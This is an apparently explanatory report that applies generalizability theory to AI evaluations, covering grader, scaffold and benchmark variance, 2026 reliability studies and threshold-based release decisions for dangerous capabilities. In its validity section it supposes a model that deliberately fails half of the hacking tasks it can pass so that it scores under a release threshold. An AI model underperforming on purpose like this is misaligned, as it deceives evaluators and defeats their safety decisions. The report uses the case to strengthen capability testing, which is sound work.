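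A majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the graders make. In *STRIVE* (2026), 11 grader configurations all misjudged the same five of 30 items. A vote among the five weakest configurations was right 33% of the time, while the best of those five alone was right 47% of the time. *CoEval* found that a large enough group of graders with the same error can reverse a ranking. Its method gives more weight to graders who agree with the others, so once there were five biased graders and four good ones, it treated the biased group as the consensus.

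Agreement between graders that use different models or prompts doesn't rule out shared errors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had AI graders predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. Graders that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the actual results. Each grader voted 16 times per test, but those votes were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

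## Scaffolds and benchmarks as sources of error, 2026

Most evaluators run every model in one scaffold on one benchmark and draw general conclusions about the models. In 2026, several studies tested such conclusions by varying the scaffold or the benchmark. Two of them seem to disagree about how much scaffolds matter.

### The same safety questions in four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered every question directly and in each of three scaffolds, leaving 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

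| Setup | How it works | Change in the share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model reads the question and answers | – |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | −7.3 points |

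The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and the scaffold only 0.5%. Even a share this small is compatible with the 7.3-point drop. The four setups' averages have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, or a variance of 0.00087. Pass/fail scores with a mean of 75% have a variance of 0.1875, more than 200 times as large. Averaging over 2,617 questions reduces the error from that larger variance to about 0.8 points but leaves the 2.9-point spread between setups unchanged.

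Map-reduce probably did so much damage because it changed the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the copies of the model that answered the separate parts rarely saw the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave three copies the whole question and combined their answers, which produced 772 safe answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice questions, the same number as direct prompting. Removing the options from otherwise identical questions changed the share of safe answers by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, although part of that change may come from the different grading method that open answers require.

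The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average gain of one point across the two. Splitting the variation among the four scores as in the earlier example with two models and two scaffolds gives a scaffold component of 0.25 squared points and an interaction component of 79. These two models are an extreme pair, so the interaction is smaller for all six models. But map-reduce changed the difference between these two models' scores by 35.6 points, which is large on a benchmark where the six models' direct scores range only from 11% to 49%.

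Gringras estimated the generalizability coefficient of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Taken at face value, 0.251 means that the error variance is about three times the variance of real differences between models. But the study covered so few models and benchmarks that the interval is too wide to support that conclusion or to rule out a fairly reliable score. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on a single combined score.

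Gringras also used Opus 4.6 as the main tool to build the test software, which could have subtly favoured the model. The map-reduce result holds without Opus.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues find that the scaffold matters a great deal. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a Princeton University group maintains. The data cover 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks.

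For each benchmark, they fitted a model on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of a pass = μ + ν_m + ν_t + ν_s + ν_mt + ν_ts + ν_ms,

where m stands for model, t for task and s for scaffold. The residual variance σ²(e) is fixed at π² / 3 ≈ 3.29. It combines attempt noise with the three-way interaction, because HAL rarely ran the same model on the same task in the same scaffold twice.

If the objects of measurement are the models, then with n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds,

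Eρ²(models) = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mt) / n_t + σ²(ms) / n_s + σ²(e) / (n_t × n_s)).

If the objects are systems, meaning models together with their scaffolds, two more components count as signal:

Eρ²(systems) = S / (S + (σ²(mt) + σ²(ts) + σ²(e)) / n_t), where S = σ²(m) + σ²(s) + σ²(ms).

The published components for GAIA, the benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, show how much this choice matters:

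| Component | Share of variance | When ranking models | When ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.2% | Signal | Signal |
| Scaffold | 19.4% | Cancels | Signal |
| Model × scaffold | 7.9% | Error | Signal |
| Task | 28.0% | Cancels | Cancels |
| Model × task | 10.2% | Error | Error |
| Task × scaffold | 3.6% | Cancels | Error |
| Residual | 26.7% | Error | Error |

GAIA has 165 tasks. With one scaffold, the coefficient for models is

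4.2 / (4.2 + 7.9 + (10.2 + 26.7) / 165) = 0.34,

while the coefficient for systems is

31.5 / (31.5 + (10.2 + 3.6 + 26.7) / 165) = 0.99.

Hardy and colleagues use medians, so their figures differ slightly, at 0.318 and 0.990. Another 165 tasks of the same kind would therefore put the systems in nearly the same order. But the ranking of models in one scaffold is a poor predictor of their ranking in another.

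The pattern recurs on all nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from papers | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
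| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Questions that require tools | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks may still fail to separate some systems with neighbouring scores, despite the high coefficients for systems. On GAIA, much of the variance between systems comes from one scaffold being better than the other for most models, a difference that would show up on almost any set of tasks.

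Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how consistently two scaffolds rank the models when both use the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement on that benchmark could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks a system solves. In a joint analysis of all nine benchmarks, there is an 84% probability that the task-by-scaffold component is larger than the model-by-task component. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

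### The ceiling on reliability from more tasks

As the number of tasks grows, σ²(mt) / n_t and σ²(e) / (n_t × n_s) approach zero. The model-by-scaffold term doesn't contain n_t, so it stays the same. The reliability of a ranking of models therefore approaches

σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(ms) / n_s).

This has the same form as Anand's ceiling for graders, so the Spearman–Brown formula can again give the ceiling for several scaffolds from the ceiling for one.

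The last column of the table gives these ceilings. The largest gain from unlimited tasks is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and six of the nine benchmarks would gain less than 0.03. The gains are small because the existing tasks already average out most of the error that more tasks could remove. On GAIA, the model-by-scaffold interaction makes up 97% of the remaining relative error.

Adding scaffolds works much better. If every model ran the same half of GAIA's tasks in each of two scaffolds, the coefficient would rise from 0.34 to 0.50, with no more runs than the full set takes in one scaffold. Even with unlimited tasks, a coefficient of 0.80 would require eight scaffolds.

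The published ceilings match the formula for a single scaffold, although Hardy and colleagues relate them to the two or three scaffolds HAL has for each benchmark. For GAIA, the published ceiling is 0.325, and the variance components give 0.35 for one scaffold and 0.52 for two. An evaluator who runs every model in both scaffolds and averages the results could therefore reach a higher ceiling than the published value.

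### Why the two studies are compatible

The scaffold effect of 0.5% in one study is compatible with the unreliable model rankings in the other because the two results describe different components. The 0.5% reflects differences between scaffolds averaged over all the models. These differences cancel when every model runs in the same scaffold, so only interactions can change the order of the models.

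The HAL data show the same pattern as Gringras's data for the same components. In the joint analysis of the nine benchmarks, benchmarks account for 29.9% of the variance, scaffolds for 4.0% and models for only 3.2%. The interactions of models with scaffolds, with benchmarks and with both add up to 3.9%, which is a small share of the total but larger than the variance between models. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is therefore about 3.2 / (3.2 + 3.9) = 0.45.

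The scaffolds also differ in kind. Gringras's three scaffolds process questions that a model can answer without any help. Many of HAL's tasks require a browser, a code repository or a set of functions, so a scaffold that handles these badly can make a task impossible. This difference alone is a reason to expect larger scaffold effects in HAL.

The dependability coefficient Φ measures the reliability of a score's level rather than of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues calculated it on the pass-rate scale. It was lower than the ranking coefficient on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even as they increased the number of tasks.

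### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

A claim about agents in general also has to extend beyond one benchmark. With n_b benchmarks and n_t tasks in each, the relative error variance is

σ²(mb) / n_b + σ²(ms) / n_s + σ²(mbs) / (n_b × n_s) + σ²(mt) / (n_b × n_t) + σ²(e) / (n_b × n_t × n_s),

where b stands for benchmark. If the total number of tasks is fixed, dividing them among more benchmarks shrinks the first and third terms and leaves the others unchanged.

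Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The next table uses their published standard deviations to show where the gain comes from. It assumes 450 runs per model. The variance between models is 0.608 on the log-odds scale.

| Contribution to relative error | One benchmark, one scaffold | Nine benchmarks, one scaffold | Nine benchmarks, two scaffolds |
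|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 450 | 450 | 225 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.270 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.065 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.303 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Model × task | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Residual | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Eρ² | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

With nine benchmarks, the model-by-scaffold interaction is the largest remaining source of error. Adding a second scaffold and halving the number of tasks would then raise the coefficient to 0.83 without extra runs.

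Because tasks contribute so little error, evaluators can also save money by using fewer of them. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. According to Hardy and colleagues, a balanced design would reach comparable reliability for about $19,000, a saving of 60%. Their headline saving of 83% comes from a design with about 14 tasks per benchmark, which would cost $8,144 and have a reliability of about 0.71. These savings are projected from running costs and leave out the work of setting up nine benchmarks.

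As a partial check, Hardy and colleagues randomly drew 15 tasks per benchmark from the existing data, 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking and had the same model in first place 83% of the time. Some of that agreement was inevitable because the full ranking includes those 15 tasks. A model still moved four places on average.

As a stronger check, Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by their simple average scores on HAL and by the model effects in the joint analysis, then compared each ranking with results on four agent benchmarks that were not part of the analysis. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for the simple averages and 0.79 for the model effects. Simple averages are at a disadvantage here because different models ran on different benchmarks and in different scaffolds. Each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement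 is not statistically significant on any single benchmark.

### Benchmarks and contributors on the Open LLM Leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same lead author, covers far more models but has no scaffold facet. It analyses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face scored openly available models on six benchmarks. It groups the models by architecture, by contributor (who submitted the model and how they documented it) and by deployment type, such as chat-tuned or merged from other models.

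| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment type | 12.5% |
| Interactions of these with the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The contributor component reflects differences in training data and methods. These differences are signal for someone choosing a model but error for a claim that one architecture is better than another, and they are twice as large as the differences between architectures.

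The shares also give a rough estimate of how well one benchmark ranks these groups of models. Differences between groups that hold across benchmarks add up to 27.2%, and the interactions with the benchmark plus the residual add up to 29.8%. The reliability of one benchmark is therefore about 27.2 / 57.0 = 0.48, close to the 0.44 for agents, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.85 for all six benchmarks. The true reliabilities may be higher, because the residual includes real differences between models in the same group. The individual interactions are uncertain because most combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment type don't occur in the data, but the sums should be more stable.

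The benefit of a larger model also varied with the circumstances. In the raw scores, the variance of this benefit was nearly as large as the square of its average, and differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of that variance.

*AI Cartography* also ranks the models by a general factor, the single ability that best explains why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. This ranking correlates at 0.86 with the published one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there, but only one model in the top 1% does. The paper attributes this to noise in the published scores. Some of the change must also come from the new definition of ability, since exceptional performance on one kind of task counts for less in a general factor.

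### How much the HAL estimates depend on assumptions

The scaffold variance components in the agent study are very uncertain despite the large number of runs, because HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds are each used on only one benchmark. When a variance is estimated from two scaffolds, the chi-square calculation used earlier for graders gives a 95% interval from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate.

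Many models also ran in only one scaffold. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so only two models ran in both of its scaffolds. On USACO, only one did. With so little overlap, the data can hardly separate how good a model is from how well it suits its scaffold.

The results for such benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the priors. Hardy and colleagues used a default prior that gives even odds that the standard deviation between scaffolds is above 1.9 log-odds units. An improvement of that size would raise a pass rate from 50% to 87%. They also published components from a classical fit without priors:

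| Benchmark | Models in more than one scaffold | Ceiling from the Bayesian components | Ceiling from the classical components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 13 of 21 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 of 24 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

The two methods agree on GAIA, where most models ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, they lead to different conclusions about whether one scaffold is enough to rank models well.

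The joint analysis of all nine benchmarks has more information because nine models appear on every benchmark and one scaffold appears on eight. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction is still wide, from 0.05 to 0.61. If the estimates of the other variance components are correct, the reliability for nine benchmarks and one scaffold, estimated at 0.75, could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.89.

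The joint result also relies on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. It separates the models better than any other benchmark, mainly in the scaffold that its developers built for it. Without CORE-Bench Hard, the projected reliability falls below two thirds. Hardy and colleagues repeated the joint analysis on 13 benchmarks from the Harbor Index, a second collection of agent tasks. Spreading tasks over more benchmarks helped there too, but those benchmarks have only three to eight tasks each.

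All these coefficients are on the log-odds scale, whereas leaderboards rank models by pass rates. The difference is greatest when scores are very low. On SciCode, where every model passes fewer than 10% of the tasks, the reliability is 0.81 in log-odds, but the published variance components for pass rates give about 0.43. Like any reliability coefficients, these apply only to the models in the data.

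The small number of repeated attempts is less of a problem for the ceilings, because attempt noise is part of the residual, which disappears with unlimited tasks. But the data can't show how much an evaluator would gain from repeating a task in the same scaffold.

### Neighbouring models on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, has better data on the interaction between models and scaffolds. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds. He estimated the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction at 3.5 percentage points, using only runs with matching settings.

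The leaderboard's published intervals include only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The interaction alone limits what a test in one scaffold can show. Each of the two models has its own interaction effect, so the standard error of the difference between them is at least √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points. Even with unlimited tasks and attempts, the difference would have to exceed 9.7 points to be significant evidence that the models differ on average across scaffolds. Averaging over six scaffolds would reduce that threshold to 4.0 points.

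Despite these results, the leaderboard's order still has meaning. Neighbours on a list of 17 models usually have similar scores, but models further apart may differ by more than 9.7 points. The published intervals are also correct for the narrower claim that one model beats another on these 89 tasks in Terminus 2, the scaffold behind the scores in Messing's comparison. The 3.5-point estimate is itself uncertain because it comes from only six scaffolds. If each scaffold contributed one independent effect and there were no other noise, the 95% interval would run from about 2.2 to 8.6 points. The estimate should be more precise than that because 17 models provide many more model–scaffold combinations, provided that the six scaffolds resemble the others to which the claim extends.

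## Judging one model against a threshold

Safety decisions often depend on whether one model's capability is below a threshold. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it passes fewer than 40% of a certain kind of hacking task. The model's rank is irrelevant to this decision, because even the weakest model on a leaderboard may pass more than 40% of the tasks.

A reliability coefficient is the wrong summary here. With one model, there are no differences between models for it to measure. With several, it falls when the models are similar, even if each score is as precise as before. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the classical formula for the standard error of a score,

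SE = s × √(1 − reliability),

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If s is 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 1.58 points. For a group of more similar models with an s of 2 points, the same standard error corresponds to a reliability of only 0.375.

### A standard error for one model

This formula usually understates the error when a score is compared with a threshold. Coefficients such as alpha use relative error, which leaves out differences in task difficulty. Those differences matter here because an unusually hard set of tasks can push a dangerous model's score below 40%. NCME therefore recommends absolute error for comparing a score with a fixed standard. In the earlier example with five models and 20 tasks, the standard error is 8.7 points with relative error and 10 points with absolute error.

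An evaluator can estimate absolute error from a single model by varying the tasks, scaffolds, prompts and graders and estimating how much each contributes to the error. With only one model, a scaffold's general quality and its fit with that model are combined in one variance component, which is acceptable because both can change the model's score. A study of other models may estimate them separately, and an evaluator who borrows its results has to add those two components together.

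Doctors do something similar when they compare a patient's blood pressure with a cutoff. Brennan discusses a 1988 study in which 40 people had their blood pressure taken three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work. For systolic pressure, the standard error of the average of three readings was 2.8 millimetres of mercury in the laboratory and 8.9 at home. To conclude with 95% confidence that a patient's pressure is below 120, a doctor would need an average below about 115 in the laboratory, or below about 105 at home. The laboratory readings are more precise, but they support a claim only about the patient's pressure in that laboratory on that day.

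### One score, two verdicts

Suppose the model scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.40. The test uses the base design from the decision studies, with 50 tasks, five attempts at each, one scaffold, one prompt and one grader. Only an underestimate would be dangerous, so the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the score plus 1.645 standard errors.

| Claim | Standard error | Upper limit | Below 0.40? |
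|---|---|---|---|
| These 50 tasks, with this scaffold, prompt and grader | 0.016 | 0.33 | Yes |
| All tasks of this kind, with this scaffold, prompt and grader | 0.055 | 0.39 | Yes |
| All tasks of this kind, with any reasonable scaffold, prompt and grader | 0.100 | 0.46 | No |

The first row concerns what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy. The verdict changes between the second and third rows, although the data are the same. With a limit of 0.46, the test can't rule out that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that it is.

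Adding tasks alone would not settle the broader claim, because the upper limit would be 0.44 even with unlimited tasks. The earlier design with five scaffolds, prompts and graders lowers the limit to 0.403 with the same 250 runs. If the score stayed at 0.30, adding six tasks to that design would bring the limit just below 0.40.

Whether a standard error is small enough depends on the distance to the threshold. Brennan describes the error-tolerance ratio, which Michael Kane proposed in 1996. It divides the typical error by the error that the decision can tolerate. If the tolerance is the distance between the model's score and the threshold, here 0.10, the ratio is 0.55 for the narrower claim and 1.0 for the broader one. The upper limit falls below the threshold only if the ratio is less than 1 / 1.645, or 0.61.

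The standard error also changes with the pass rate, which is why Lertap 5, a program for analysing tests, reports it at the cut score. The variance of pass/fail scores is 0.21 at a pass rate of 30% and 0.24 at the 40% threshold. If all the variance components grow in the same proportion, the standard error for the narrower claim is 0.059 at the threshold. The model then has to score below 0.303, so a score of 0.30 is only just low enough.

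### Brennan and Kane's index for a cut score

Educational testing has the same problem with mastery tests, which compare each pupil with a fixed standard. Brennan and Kane (1977), in *Signal/Noise Ratios for Domain-Referenced Tests*, developed three ratios of signal to noise for such tests. The noise is the same in all three, but the signal depends on the decision that someone wants to make. Their dependability index for a cut score λ counts the distance from the cut score as part of the signal:

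Φ(λ) = (σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)),

where μ is the average universe score of the models, σ²(m) is the variance between models and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. In the example with five models and 20 tasks, σ²(m) is 0.02 and σ²(Δ) is 0.01. If μ were 0.30, the index would be 0.67 for a cut score of 0.30, 0.75 for 0.40 and 0.95 for 0.70. The test classifies models more dependably when the cut score is far from their average.

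The evaluator knows only the observed average, however, and chance errors in that average make the squared distance too large. The correction is to subtract the average's estimated variance, which in this example is

0.02 / 5 + 0.05 / 20 + 0.15 / 100 = 0.008.

With an observed average of 0.30 and a cut score of 0.40, the squared distance falls from 0.01 to 0.002, and the index from 0.75 to 0.69.

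Brennan interprets the index as a measure of agreement between two tests with different random tasks. For each model, we subtract the cut score from both of its scores and multiply the differences. If a model scores 0.30 and 0.35 and the cut score is 0.40, the product is (−0.10) × (−0.05) = +0.005. If it scores 0.30 and 0.45, the product is −0.005, because the scores are on opposite sides of the cut score. The index is the average product divided by its largest possible value. It is not the proportion of models that land on the same side both times, because scores far from the cut score count more.

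Φ(λ) is useful when one test has to sort many models around the same threshold, such as when a regulator screens every new release. It can be much higher than the coefficient for ranking. In an invented example from Brennan, ten people each have two scores. The coefficient for ranking people by the difference between their scores is 0.30, but the index for telling those differences apart from zero is 0.50. An evaluator could use the same calculation to check whether a new tool improves models' scores, even if the data can't show which model improves most.

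For a single model, σ²(m) drops out of the formula, and μ becomes that model's own universe score. Squaring the distance is then a serious defect because it removes the sign, so a model at 0.50 would get the same value as a model at 0.30. A decision about one model therefore needs the upper limit instead.

### When nearly every attempt fails

The upper limits so far assume that errors are roughly normal, which is reasonable for a score of 0.30 but not for a score near zero. If a model attempts 50 tasks once each and fails them all, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0, so the upper limit is also zero. But a model with a pass rate of 5.8% would fail all 50 about 5% of the time, so the correct 95% upper limit is 5.8%. With one pass in 50, the normal approximation gives 5.3%, but the exact limit is 9.1%. To show that a pass rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 tasks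 with no passes.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't necessarily lower the upper limit on the pass rate. If the model fails five attempts at each of the 50 tasks, treating all 250 as independent gives an upper limit of 1.2%. But suppose the model always passes 4% of such tasks and always fails the rest. Then 13% of random draws of 50 tasks would include none it can pass, so 250 failures can't rule out a pass rate of 4%. The data also give no estimate of the intraclass correlation ρ when every result is the same. The safer limit is therefore 5.8%, based on the 50 tasks.

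Hardy and colleagues analyse pass/fail results directly because normal approximations are especially misleading when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Their approach still requires informative tasks. In the Rasch model, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099 when p is 1%, so about 25 tasks that the model has a 1% chance of passing provide as much information as one that it passes half the time. Adding easier tasks to the test would show more precisely how close the model is to passing the hard ones.

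### The average scaffold and the strongest one

A more basic objection to the calculation is that the universe score is an average over scaffolds, but a claim about danger concerns the best scaffold that an adversary or a developer could build. A model that can carry out a serious attack with one scaffold is dangerous even if it can't with most others.

Averaging over scaffolds can make a model look safer when the model hasn't changed. If a model averages 0.30 over five scaffolds and the evaluator adds a sixth with which it scores zero, the average falls to 0.25.

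In the example, the scaffold variance component is 0.004, so the standard deviation between scaffolds is 0.063. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.07 here. The next table assumes that the model's average pass rate is exactly 0.30 and that scaffold effects are normally distributed.

| Scaffolds tried | Expected pass rate in the best one | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.40 |
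|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.46 | over 99% |

An adversary who tries 20 scaffolds will therefore probably find one that takes the model over the threshold, even though the average is well below it.

Real differences between scaffolds may be much larger. For one model, the scaffold and model-by-scaffold components both count. On GAIA, Hardy and colleagues' published values imply a combined standard deviation of about 1.8 log-odds units. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would then raise a pass rate from 30% to about 73%. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only two scaffolds, but it shows how far an average could be from the strongest result.

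Attackers can also repeat attempts and keep the successes. In the four-task example from the beginning, the mean pass rate is 50%, but with ten attempts at each task, the model would on average pass 74% of the tasks at least once. Retrying helps most when ρ is low and doesn't help at all when ρ is 1. A threshold for a single attempt is therefore too lenient if an attacker can try ten times without being caught.

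An evaluator can answer the objection by treating the tested scaffolds as fixed and reporting the best result. The evaluator then claims only that the model stays below the threshold in every scaffold tested, which requires the best scaffold's own upper limit to be below 0.40. If that scaffold has a pass rate of 0.37, the test would need about 450 tasks with five attempts at each, assuming the same variance components.

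The highest of several scores also tends to be partly luck. If each of five scaffolds makes one attempt at each of the 50 tasks, the highest observed score will average 0.39, but the true pass rate of the scaffold that achieves it will average 0.36. This error is cautious because it overstates the pass rate, and the evaluator can remove it by running the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

The evaluator can also estimate the upper end of the distribution of pass rates across scaffolds, but this requires many scaffolds. Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that a limit is above the model's pass rate in 95% of all scaffolds. If scaffold effects are normally distributed and there is no other noise, the limit is 4.2 estimated standard deviations above the average when the estimate comes from five scaffolds, and 2.4 when it comes from 20. With an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation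 of 0.063, the limits are 0.57 and 0.45.

Both answers are weak when the claim is about the future. Developers work to improve scaffolds, so next year's will not be random draws from this year's. If new tools raise the model's pass rate in every scaffold, a limit based on the old scaffolds may be too low, however many of them the evaluator tested. The evaluator can leave a margin below the threshold and retest the model when better scaffolds appear, but the variance between current scaffolds can't determine how large the margin should be.

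Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes searching for better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and sometimes training the model on similar tasks. For a threshold claim, elicitation matters more than a representative sample of ordinary scaffolds, because the claim is about what the model can do at its best.

The choice of tasks raises a similar problem. A model can be below the threshold on average but far above it on one dangerous kind of task. Gringras advises against basing a deployment decision on a single combined safety score.

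### Reliability and validity

A test is valid for a claim to the extent that its scores support that claim, and reliability alone does not make it valid. Suppose a model can pass 60% of the hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those, so it scores 0.30. If it does this in every scaffold and on every attempt, its variance components can be the same as those of a model that does its best and passes 30%. Both models would then have the same upper limit of 0.39, even though the first can pass 60% of the tasks.

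Leaked tasks can also produce a precise but misleading score. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring which models saw the questions during training. When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, this error is usually cautious, because memorised answers raise the score. The error is more dangerous when a high score is meant to show that a model is safe, as in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

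Results from other models can help find leaked tasks. The Rasch model predicts the probability p that each AI model passes each task, and a leaked task produces passes where p is low. The outfit statistic averages the squared differences between results and predictions, each divided by p(1 − p), and its expected value is 1. If a weak model with p = 0.05 passes a task, the term for that result is 0.95² / (0.05 × 0.95) = 19. An evaluator can also keep some tasks private and compare the model's scores on private and public tasks.

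A third kind of error arises when the tasks don't measure the capability in question. Hardy and colleagues point out that even if scores generalize to new tasks of the same kind, the benchmark may not represent real-world use. For example, a model might fail short hacking puzzles but still be able to help an experienced attacker over several weeks.

Standardising a test can make this worse. Brennan uses an argument by Kane to explain why higher reliability sometimes comes with lower validity. In the earlier example with models, tasks and graders, the coefficient for one task and one grader is 0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71 for a claim about that task alone and 0.25 / 0.56 = 0.45 for a claim about all tasks of this kind. If the model-by-task component were 0.35 instead of 0.15, the first coefficient would rise to 0.79 and the second would fall to 0.33.

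Kane treats the narrow claim as a matter of reliability and the broad one as a matter of validity. On this view, generalizability theory can measure part of a test's validity if the evaluator samples the conditions the broad claim covers. If a benchmark contains only multiple-choice questions about hacking, its variance components can't show how well the scores predict success at hacking a real network. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends measuring each ability in at least two formats, which would let an evaluator compare a model's answers to questions with its attempts at practical tasks.
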